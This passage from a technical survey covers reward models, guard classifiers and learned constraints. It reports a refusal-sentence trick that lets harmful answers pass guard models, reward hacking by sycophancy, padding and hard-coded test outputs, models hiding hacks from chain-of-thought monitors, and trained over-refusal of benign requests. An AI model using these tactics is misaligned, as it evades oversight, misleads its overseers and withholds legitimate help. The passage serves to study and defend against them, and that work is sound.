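In tests with two students, three judge models and four sets of prompts, the mixture beat GAD in all 24 combinations, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average for each student and judge. Ma and colleagues point out that these combinations are far from independent because they share prompts and answers. They also tracked the discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's. In one run with 748 updates, accuracy fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with the mixture. Because the student changes along with the discriminator, these dips don't show which of the two became steadier.

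### Telling policies apart as a general foundation

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, argue that recognising which policy wrote an answer is a good basis for any reward model, and not just for imitation. Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial model π_init, which keeps the model from drifting too far. The best possible policy under this objective is

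π*(y|x) = π_init(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_init(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

*Direct Preference Optimization* relies on the same identity, which makes every reward a log ratio between two policies. Dou and colleagues infer that a model able to measure how policies differ has learned most of what a reward model needs.

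The algebra is correct, but not every log ratio is a good reward. In the earlier example, if the smaller model is the starting point and β = 1, the best policy under the log ratio between the larger and smaller models is the larger model itself, including the bold headings in 90% of its answers. That is fine for a builder who wants a copy of the larger model, but the algebra gives no way to separate the model's accuracy from its formatting.

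Their method, POLAR, avoids the worst of this by never treating one author as the good one. The reward model receives a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. In the first stage of training, it learns to score a candidate higher if the same model wrote the reference. The researchers draw the models from a large and varied pool, and any model in the pool can write the reference. Bold headings therefore don't raise the score in general, though they can still help when the reference has them.

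In the second stage, one model generates three answers to a prompt and people rank them. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Because all three answers come from the same model, the reward model can't use an answer's source to predict its rank. This is nearly the opposite of the method that Curci and colleagues criticise.

On questions about science and technology, POLAR's 7-billion-parameter version agreed with people's rankings 81.0% of the time, against 54.8% for the best competitor. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, while a competing reward model about ten times POLAR's size raised it to 49.6. The researchers also removed the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives average benchmark scores for another language model,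 InternLM3-8B, which started at 56.5.

| How they trained the reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| The same, after learning to tell policies apart | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Learning to tell policies apart added 2.4 to 3.2 points, so it teaches something useful beyond the policies' quirks. However, every version in the table also had human rankings, and the experiments don't show how the first stage would do as a reward without them. The researchers also didn't test whether a wrong answer can score highly by copying the reference's layout and tone, a likely flaw in a model trained to recognise which policy wrote an answer.

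POLAR also needs a reference answer for every prompt during reinforcement learning. If one strong language model writes all of them, every answer is judged against that model's habits, much as answers in GAD are judged against the teacher's.

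## Filters trained on examples of bad output

A reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, but a guard model classifies each text separately as harmful or harmless. The service using the guard then blocks the text or lets it through. To train a guard, builders need thousands of examples of each kind. Harmful answers are harder to get because most language models now refuse to write them, so builders often use a different model to write those.

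### What the labels add

In Feng and colleagues' setup, the safety-trained model, which writes the harmless answers, corresponds to the expert, and the model without safety training, which writes the harmful ones, corresponds to the learner. When a robot's builders compare expert and learner, they give the learner's label to everything it does, including a harmless drive along a wall. In a guard's training set, however, the label describes the answer rather than the model that wrote it, so a harmless answer from the model without safety training can still count as harmless.

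Labeling answers by their content instead of by which model wrote them helps less than one might expect. Suppose a safety-trained model writes 500 answers, all harmless, and another model writes 500, of which 400 are harmful. Whatever the content, the first model ends 80% of its answers with an offer of further help, and the second ends 10% that way. If the filter's builders label answers by author, the offer is 8 times as common among the "harmless" answers as among the "harmful" ones. If they label by content, the second model's 100 harmless answers move to the harmless group, and the offer is still 6.8 times as common there (410 out of 600, against 40 out of 400).

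Every label in the second version is correct, so rechecking the labels wouldn't remove the artifact. The set lacks harmful answers that end with an offer of help. Builders can write and add such answers, but only after noticing that the set has none.

### Refusals in two public training sets

An August 2026 audit by Feng and colleagues found a gap of this kind. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are refusals, and none of these is labeled "harmful". In GR-Train, another public dataset, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A classifier that is given only whether an answer refuses should therefore ideally set the odds that a refusal is harmless at 172 to 1 on GR-Train and at infinity on WildGuardMix.

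These labels may well be right, since an answer that only refuses does no harm. But an answer can also refuse and then give the dangerous instructions anyway. WildGuardMix has no example of such an answer labeled "harmful", so the data don't determine the ideal output for it, and the guard's actual output depends on what it learned from other texts.

The researchers tested nine guards with added refusal sentences. They counted how often at least one of three refusals changed a correct verdict of "harmful" to "harmless", and did the same with three control sentences. The last column below follows from the recall and F1 scores they report for the unaltered test set of 282 harmful and 1,406 harmless answers, but it isn't in their paper.

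| Guard | Training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control | Harmless answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 2.4% |

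For the two guards at the bottom, a refusal had hardly more effect than an unrelated sentence. Their training set, Aegis2, includes 5,200 harmless answers from the language model Gemma 2 27B. These answers refuse, offer other help, explain the danger or move the conversation to a safer topic. Many don't contain a refusal, so a guard can't sort the data just by checking for one.

The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in size, underlying language model and the rest of their training data. Nobody trained the same guard with and without the 5,200 answers. Adding these answers could also create a new artifact. One model wrote them all, so a guard could learn to associate that model's writing habits with the label "harmless". The audit didn't test for this.

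The shortcut also appears in guards whose training data is secret. On the same test, refusals flipped 6% to 18% of verdicts from four versions of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. A fragment that shared a few words with refusals but didn't refuse anything flipped no verdicts, so the shared words were not enough to cause the effect. Sentences that expressed a refusal more completely flipped more verdicts.

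Some guards also report separately whether an answer is a refusal. When an added refusal sentence flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, the refusal output also switched in only 62% of cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, it switched in 19%. Refusal wording can thus count towards a "harmless" verdict without changing whether the guard classifies the answer as a refusal.

### A repair and its side effect

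Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut from seven finished guards without retraining them. They gave every attention head and neuron, which are small components of the network, an on/off switch. An algorithm set the switches so that the components left on reproduced the guard's normal verdicts, while those switched off, when run on their own, reproduced the wrong verdicts that refusals had caused. The algorithm used 300 examples of these wrong verdicts and 150 ordinary answers, and a penalty kept the switched-off group small. The researchers then deleted that group, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

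After the repair, a refusal could get an average of 3.44% of harmful answers past the guards, down from 16.39%. On a second test set, the average fell from 20.35% to 4.14%. The guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. However, the repair used the same three refusal sentences as the test, so these figures don't show how the repaired guards would handle different wording.

The researchers report that the guards' ordinary performance was broadly unchanged, because the average F1 score on the first test set fell by only 0.3 points. F1 combines two kinds of error:

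F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The unchanged F1 hides a shift from misses to false alarms. Counts calculated from the published scores show that the seven guards together caught 1,414 harmful answers before the repair and 1,514 after it, while their false alarms rose from 366 to 566. They flagged two more harmless answers for every extra harmful one they caught. LlamaGuard3 1B changed the most, going from 79 false alarms to 168, or 12% of all the harmless answers.

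Part of the improvement may therefore come from guards outputting "harmful" more often, since a refusal could never flip the verdict of a guard that flagged everything. That extra flagging can't be the main explanation for WildGuard, whose failures fell from 37.7% to 2.9% with only 18 more false alarms, but it could account for much of the change in the LlamaGuard3 models.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

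When a filter raises a false alarm, someone with a legitimate question usually gets no answer. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it is the language-model equivalent of a false constraint. Refusing the prompts that use "charge" or "punish" figuratively is one example, and the density ratio explains why such refusals happen.

Suppose the word "poison" appears in 10% of the harmful prompts in a training set and 0.2% of the harmless ones, and the set has equal numbers of each. An ideal classifier that uses only this word gives any prompt containing it a 98% probability of being harmful. But if just one real prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the correct figure is about 5%. The rest are harmless prompts, from people with a sick dog or writing a crime novel, for example. A builder who knows the real share can correct for it by raising the threshold, but the filter will then miss some harmful prompts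 that contain few other signs of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* deals with the cause more directly by using paired prompts that share alarming words but differ in intent, so that within the pairs the word is equally common in harmful and harmless prompts.

The same arithmetic applies to a guard's test results. WildGuard caught 190 of the 282 harmful answers in the test above and flagged 29 of the 1,406 harmless ones, so 87% of its flags were correct. If it screened 100,000 answers of which 100 were harmful, with the same error rates, it would catch about 67 of them and flag about 2,060 harmless answers, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. Real traffic is probably easier to classify, since the test set concentrates on 13 categories of harm, but a false alarm rate that looks small in a benchmark can still mean that nearly all the answers a guard blocks are harmless.

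Language models can also refuse too much without any filter. In a test reported in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning made a model so cautious that it refused 23.4% of demonstrably benign requests. The researchers traced this to 19 features of the reward, which responded to stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety. A classifier that responds to refusal wording can therefore let harmful text through when developers use it as a guard, and teach a model to refuse harmless requests when they use it as a reward.

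### Detecting hacks by what reinforcement learning changed

People who build guards collect bad answers from any model that will produce them. IR³ and a related method instead study the bad behaviour a model develops when it learns to exploit the reward during its own training.

IR³ begins by training a network to distinguish a model's answers after reinforcement learning from its answers before. For each prompt, the network gets one answer from the later model and four from the earlier one, and learns to pick out the later model's answer. The ideal score is again the log density ratio of the two sources, so it reflects everything that reinforcement learning changed, whether an improvement or a hack. This suits the researchers, who want to find out what the model learned to pursue. In tests with five known reward models, the recovered score ranked answers much as the true reward did, with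 rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

Separating hacks from improvements takes more information. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activations as a small number of active features, breaks the score into a sum of contributions. The researchers then take a set of answers that they already know to be hacks, about 100 to 500 of them, and calculate for each feature

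(average contribution on the hacks − average on general data) / standard deviation on general data.

They flag every feature that raises the score on the hacks and for which this number is above 2. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, this flagged 22 features, for things like restating a point and adding needless caveats.

The total contribution of the flagged features was higher for a random hacked answer than for a random clean one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of hacking, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward. After the researchers retrained the overcautious model with a penalty on these features, it refused 8.2% of benign requests, down from 23.4%, and 91.2% of truly harmful ones, up from 89.8%.

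The density ratio doesn't show which differences are bad, so the method relies on known hacks for that judgement. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits it to kinds of hacking that someone has already recognised. The choice of hacks could also skew the results. If most of them came from medical questions, the method would penalise features for medical vocabulary, because those would also differ from the general data. The researchers' significance test wouldn't catch this, because it compares the hacks with random samples of the same general data. They don't report testing a detector built from one model's hacks on another model's hacks.

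### Training a model to produce the hacks

The second method does without a list of known hacks. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model to find hacks and another to detect them:

1. The "Hacker", a language model, learns by reinforcement learning to raise the score of a frozen reward model.
2. The "Auditor", a small classifier, learns to separate the Hacker's answers from the preferred answers in a preference dataset. It doesn't receive the text. Its input is the reward model's internal activations, just before they become a score.
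3. The Hacker loses reward for answers that the Auditor recognises, so it has to look for hacks that the Auditor misses.
4. The researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new model on the reward R × A^γ, where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity.

In a test on answers with similarly high rewards, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for hacks. With γ at 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4%. Raising γ suppresses more hacks but eventually takes too much reward from genuine answers.

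Step 2 faces the same difficulty as the delivery robot's classifier, because not everything the Hacker writes is a hack. The researchers therefore give each of its answers a score,

S = (1 − C) × G,

and use only high-scoring answers as negatives. G is the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. C measures whether the answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does, inside the reward model. Suppose the rejected answer earns 1 point, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 5, so G is 1. If the Hacker's answer improves on the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer (C = 0.9), S is only 0.1. If it gets its points in some other way (C = 0.2), S is 0.8.

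The researchers compared several ways to choose the negatives, on three kinds of hacking. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming means passing a programming task's tests by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. Length is the average number of tokens per answer.

| Training of the final model | Sycophancy | Length | Gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
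| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With an Auditor, unfiltered negatives | 40.3% | 186 | 27.9% |
| With an Auditor, negatives filtered by S | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |
| With an Auditor, negatives verified as hacks | 37.2% | 163 | 19.8% |

Even the unfiltered comparison removed most of the increase in sycophancy and length and about half of the increase in gaming. The filter helped further, especially with gaming, and worked at least as well as checking each negative against the true measure of hacking. The final model solved slightly more programming tasks than one trained without an Auditor and was almost as helpful.

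But the Auditor's genuine examples come from a dataset and its hacks come from the Hacker, so it may partly recognise the Hacker's style. The test that gave 0.89 and 0.21 doesn't rule this out, because its genuine answers came from the dataset too. Beigi and colleagues did check whether the Auditor had merely learned the direction used to calculate C. Its accuracy hardly fell on a test set where that direction was misleading, but they report no similar test for authorship. The drop in gaming is better evidence that the Auditor detects actual hacks, because a single model writes all the answers in the final training and a separate measure counts the cheating.

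That final model is a new policy, so the Auditor works on answers from a model other than the Hacker. Both policies, however, start from the same language model and exploit the same reward model. The researchers repeated the procedure for three language models but didn't test one model's Auditor on another's hacks. Moving an Auditor to a different reward model would probably require retraining, because its input is the activations of the reward model it was trained with.

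Auditors were also tested on kinds of hacking they hadn't trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length ranked genuine answers above hacks of the other kind 75% to 77% of the time, nearly as often as it did for the kind it had trained on. When either the training or the test involved gaming, the figure was only 55% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). A builder therefore can't assume that an Auditor will recognise a kind of hack that its Hacker never produced.

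Freezing the Auditor is also risky. In Ye and colleagues' distillation experiments, a student model learned to exploit the frozen discriminator in about 300 steps. Beigi and colleagues expect their Auditor to hold up better because it has already trained against a model rewarded for evading it and kept training on a store of up to 1,000 past hacks that had fooled it. In their training runs, the true quality of the answers collapsed without the Auditor but not with it.

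### Penalising the words instead of the act

A model trained to satisfy a filter learns to avoid whatever the filter responds to, which may be only a sign of the bad behaviour. Suppose a developer rewarded a model for low harm scores from a guard with the refusal shortcut. The model could get the reward by adding refusals to harmful answers, without making those answers any less dangerous.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of cheating. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning on programming tasks. This can work far better than checking only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward also produced more capable and better aligned models, at least while the optimisation was light.

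Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored the run by counting those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

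The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, but with far fewer of the words that a simple monitor might search for.

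In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

A model may learn to leave misbehaviour out of its reasoning even when only its final output is penalised. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model only for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated, and the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too. They suspect that the same would happen in more realistic training.

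Developers can also make this mistake without noticing. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it happened several times at Anthropic, though the company doesn't currently rely much on readable reasoning when it assesses risk. Redwood Research warns that such accidents can hide how often current models game their training. Later models might also inherit the habit of leaving things out of their reasoning, because developers sometimes use an existing model's reasoning to start training the next one.

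## Testing whether a learned constraint marks a real boundary

Most published evaluations of learned constraints require a known true rule. Liu and colleagues planted the constraints in their benchmark because nobody knows the exact rules that human drivers follow. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) also compares learned constraints with a known set, and finds that false ones become much rarer as demonstrations accumulate. *ILCL* (2025) moves learned constraints to new, randomly generated environments, trains policies there and counts the runs that break the true rule. These results help a builder choose an algorithm, but they can't show whether the constraint that algorithm infers from the builder's own data is right.

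Even when the true rule is known, a useless constraint can have a low violation count. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with the constraint that had rejected everything, which was learned only from simulated negatives. On two of the five tasks, these policies never broke the rule, because the robots hardly did anything. On average, that constraint also ranked forbidden states above allowed ones slightly more reliably than the full method did (78% against 75%). A builder should therefore also measure how much ordinary behaviour a constraint allows.

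The checks below don't require a complete list of what is forbidden. They run roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score expert behaviour kept out of training | False constraints where experts go | Missed dangers, and places no expert goes | Published for imitation learning |
| Infer the constraint again with a different learner | Bans that depend on one learner's habits | Weaknesses the learners share | Proposal |
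| Run the inference where nothing is forbidden | How much the method flags by mistake | Whether it finds a real limit | Proposal |
| Ask whether flagged behaviour would earn more than the expert's | Bans without evidence behind them | Real limits that cost nothing to obey | Published for simulated runs, a proposal for finished constraints |
| Change one feature and keep the rest | Reliance on an artifact | Features nobody thought to change | Published for text and robot images |
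| Ask a person with authority about a sample | The share of flags that are right | Rare errors outside the sample | Published for reward models, a proposal for constraints |

### Expert behaviour kept out of training

The builders set aside some of the expert's trips before training and later count how often the constraint flags them. The expert is assumed to respect the rule, so each flag comes from either a false constraint or a lapse by the expert. In the earlier numerical example, the constraint learned with the clumsy delivery robot banned the walls and the corridor. The person spends 6% of the driving time there, so the constraint would flag about 6% of the person's time in a fresh set of trips. Researchers have used the same check on video games and robot arms to catch discriminators that had memorised their demonstrations.

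The builders should set aside whole trips rather than single frames. If the constraint flags nothing in 60 independent trips, the builders can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 5% of such trips.

A constraint that forbids nothing always passes this check. The check is also weak in places experts rarely visit. If one trip in 100 uses the side corridor, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 trips will use it. More trips of the same kind may not help at all. In the grid experiment by Shah and colleagues, for example, the builders would need a walker with different preferences to expose the wrongly marked dry tiles.

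### Whether there are enough demonstrations

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a yes-or-no test of whether a learned constraint marks a real boundary. The builder chooses a confidence level, such as 80%, and a reward that the final policy must reach.

For each run, the method estimates φ, which can be read as the share of people who would judge the run safe. A beta distribution represents the uncertainty about φ, and its two parameters work like counts of votes for "safe" and "unsafe". A neural network compares the run with every demonstration, and each comparison adds a fraction of a vote to each count. The constraint uses a cautious value φ*, chosen so that φ is at least φ* with the required probability.

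Suppose the comparisons for a run add up to 8 votes for "safe" and 2 for "unsafe". The most likely value of φ is 0.8, but at 90% confidence the cautious value is only 0.58. With ten times as many votes in the same proportion, the most likely value is still 0.8, but the cautious value rises to 0.74. Having few demonstrations therefore leads to a strict constraint, which usually produces a policy with low reward. If the policy falls short of the target reward, the builder collects more demonstrations, which should loosen the constraint, and tries again until the policy reaches the target.

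The researchers tested this on a simulated walking robot with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, at 80% confidence. Fewer than 20% of runs broke the true rule in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. The method did worse on a task in which a cart balances a pole, where more than 30% of runs broke the rule at 70% confidence.

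The confidence level is the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, so it doesn't measure whether the learned constraint is too strict. Even a constraint that forbids everything satisfies it at any level. Only the reward target can be used to detect false constraints. Subramanian and colleagues also treat the confidence level as a limit on violations, which is not quite right, because a policy might break the true rule in every run if the learned constraint is too loose.

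Besides a lack of demonstrations, a "no" can result from a target that is out of reach even under the true constraint, or from a clumsy learner. If the learner is clumsy, more trips by a careful person wouldn't remove the ban on the walls. It makes sense to rule out these causes before collecting more demonstrations. The method also assumes that the experts never break the rule, and it becomes slow with many demonstrations because it compares every run with all of them.

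### A different learner

If a ban comes from one learner's habits, it may disappear when the builders repeat the inference with another learner. They could change the training algorithm, the random starting point or the length of training. Training the new learner for much longer is the most useful change, because clumsiness is the weakness the builders most want to remove.

The machine should stay the same, because the results of Qadri and colleagues imply that constraints from two different machines can differ and both be correct.

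This check follows from the density ratio, and no one appears to have published it as a test for false constraints. Changing the learner doesn't change the demonstrations, so if the person never used the side corridor, every learner that goes there will produce a ban on it. The builders can partly address this by also splitting the demonstrations in half and using a different half for each inference.

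### A place with nothing to forbid

Suppose the builders cover the stairwell with a strong plate, so that no part of the floor is off limits, and then repeat the procedure. Any place it now flags is a false constraint.

In an invented version of this experiment, the person now takes the shortcut and spends 80% of the time on the open floor, 14% at the covered stairs, 5% along the walls and 1% in the corridor. The clumsy learner's shares are still 60%, 10%, 25% and 5%. The ideal classifier gives the open floor 0.43 and the stairs 0.42, both below the threshold of 0.7, so it flags neither. It still gives the walls and the corridor 0.83, the same as when the stairs were open, so only the flag at the stair edge depended on the danger.

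Scobee and Sastry came close to running a test with no constraint in their experiment with people walking around an obstacle. They first recorded people crossing the empty space and learned a reward from those paths, so they only had to infer constraints that explained what changed when the obstacle appeared. A test with no constraint would also infer constraints from a fresh set of walks through the empty space and count the squares marked as constrained.

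The results carry over to the real floor only if both drivers otherwise behave the same. A person who slows down near an open stairwell won't do so near a covered one, so the test could miss a false ban on slow driving. Some constraints can't be removed, so the builders need a simulator or a different building, which will differ in other ways too. A method that never flags anything would pass, so the builders also need a run with a known danger to see whether the method finds it.

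### Whether the flagged behaviour would have paid off

Evidence supports a ban only if the expert gave up reward by obeying it. To check this, the builders can compute the best run through each flagged place and compare its reward with the expert's. In the office, this check would support the ban on the stairwell but not the ban on the walls.

The check would also support a ban on the harmless route past the copy room. Failing the check doesn't show that a place is safe either, because obeying some real bans, such as the one on diagonal moves in Scobee and Sastry's grid, leaves the agent almost no worse off.

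Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the argument for short stretches of behaviour. Suppose an altered stretch earns more than the expert's, counting what the robot could still earn afterwards within the rules. If that stretch broke no rules, following it with the best permitted continuation would give a permitted run that beats the expert's. That can't happen if the expert already earns the most the rules allow, so the altered stretch must break a rule.

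In their tests with known rules, nearly all the simulated runs with higher reward broke a rule. How strongly higher reward indicates a violation depends on how common violations already were. For an ant robot with a speed limit, 85% of the states in the selected runs were forbidden, compared with 23% in ordinary non-expert data. For a walking robot, the figures were 97% and 74%, so higher reward was much weaker evidence of a violation.

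The simulated runs also have to be long enough, because simulating only one step ahead can miss most violations. With a limit on a hopping robot's foot angle, 8% of the selected runs were in violation after one step and 72% were after 24 steps. On a running robot with a position limit, the share rose from zero to 83%.

### Changing one feature

The builders can test whether a constraint relies on lighting by putting the robot in the same spot with the lights on and then off. If the constraint's output changes, it relies on an artifact. Published checks of this kind are the matched starting positions in the block-lifting experiments and the added refusals in the audit of guard models. All of these checks require someone to suspect a particular feature first.

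Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for suspects in text classifiers. Their main test is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure, which they published in August 2026, has six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example. One line checks whether the second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never".
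2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and the program removes duplicates. This reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. The program tests whether each pattern goes together with a label in 70% of a 5,000-example sample, with a correction for the large number of tests. Patterns that pass must pass again on the other 30%. The ten best go forward.
4. The program looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. It keeps patterns for which the classifier still chooses the associated label unusually often.
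5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. The classifier "uses" the pattern if the edits lower its probability for the associated label by a statistically significant amount that averages more than 3 percentage points.
6. The same code sorts the training data by pattern and label. The researchers use these groups to rebalance the data and retrain the classifier.

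BERT, an older language model trained for this task, used nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a more robust successor, used only six. When the edits reduced the number of shared words, the probability of "implies" fell by an average of 15 points. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same data, so statistics on the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

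The pattern with the strongest link to its label failed the test on both models. It combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second, and it multiplies the odds of "contradicts" by 10. Ravuru and Srivastava take the result as a sign that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. This result is weak evidence for that, because they had only 27 distinct examples to edit. The average drop was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that BERT did use, so the test may have been too small.

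Their sentiment test is a clearer example. In each of two sets of film reviews, they found ten patterns, such as the presence of "terrible" or "excellent", that on average multiplied the odds of a label by about 5. They had enough examples to test five patterns in one set and eight in the other. BERT used none of them, and the average change was below 1 point. This is expected, because an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to express the criticism in some other way, which the classifier still recognises. Retraining on data rebalanced for the eight patterns barely changed accuracy, from 92.1% to 91.9%. A builder who relied on correlation would have corrected a fault that didn't exist. The test used a single training run of one model.

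Where the classifiers did use the patterns, retraining could help. On a test set designed to expose reliance on shared words, the best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about 4 points. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on ordinary test data.

They also applied the procedure to a classifier of toxic comments and measured its accuracy on the worst group, where each group combines a label with an identity mentioned in the comment. Retraining only the last layer raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups. For every identity, another retraining method made BERT more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones, compared with using groups based on single words. As with the repair of the guard models, one kind of error had partly replaced the other.

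Whoever edits an example must know that the correct label stays the same. A person who reviewed 100 accepted edits judged that 94 had kept the label and 98 had removed the pattern. Edits can still change other things, and they often remove several patterns at once, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of each. The search also can't find patterns that can't be written as a line of code, such as a writer's overall style.

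Applying this to a robot's constraint is only a proposal so far. The code could check brightness or distance from the nearest wall, and a simulator could change one at a time. The builders know that changing the brightness doesn't change the true verdict. But moving the robot away from a wall would show only that the constraint responds to walls, and the builders would have to ask someone whether walls are really off limits.

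### Asking someone with authority

Someone who can decide what is forbidden, such as the building's safety manager, should judge each place, rather than someone who merely drives well. The manager should do this without being told what the constraint flagged. Checking every place may be impractical, but a sample is enough to estimate how often the flags are right. Running the inference with two different learners helps the builders choose which places to sample.

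In this invented example, constraint A flags 200 cells of the floor and constraint B flags 150, with 120 cells in common. The manager inspects 20 random cells from each group.

| Cells | Number | Forbidden among 20 inspected | Estimated number forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by both | 120 | 18 | 108 |
| Flagged only by A | 80 | 3 | 12 |
| Flagged only by B | 30 | 2 | 3 |

About 120 of the 200 cells A flags (60%) are really forbidden, compared with about 90% of the cells that both A and B flag. Keeping only the overlap would remove about 95 false flags but lose about 15 of the 123 forbidden cells. If some of those are at the stair edge, the loss outweighs the gain. The manager could instead inspect the other 70 disputed cells and settle them all.

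These estimates are rough. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 70% to 97%. The total of 123 also leaves out forbidden cells that neither constraint flags. If the floor has 1,000 cells, 770 are unflagged, and even if a sample of 20 of them contained no forbidden cells, there could still be about 100 among the 770. The unflagged cells need a much larger sample, or one concentrated where a mistake would be serious.

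Agreement between A and B is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two learners with the same weakness will learn the same false constraint. If both scrape along the walls, the overlap will include the wall cells, and in a building with more walls, most of the overlap could be wrongly flagged. The manager's sample can reveal this problem. If the two allowed cells among the 20 sampled from the overlap both lie along a wall, the builders should have the other wall cells inspected before they trust the remaining flags.
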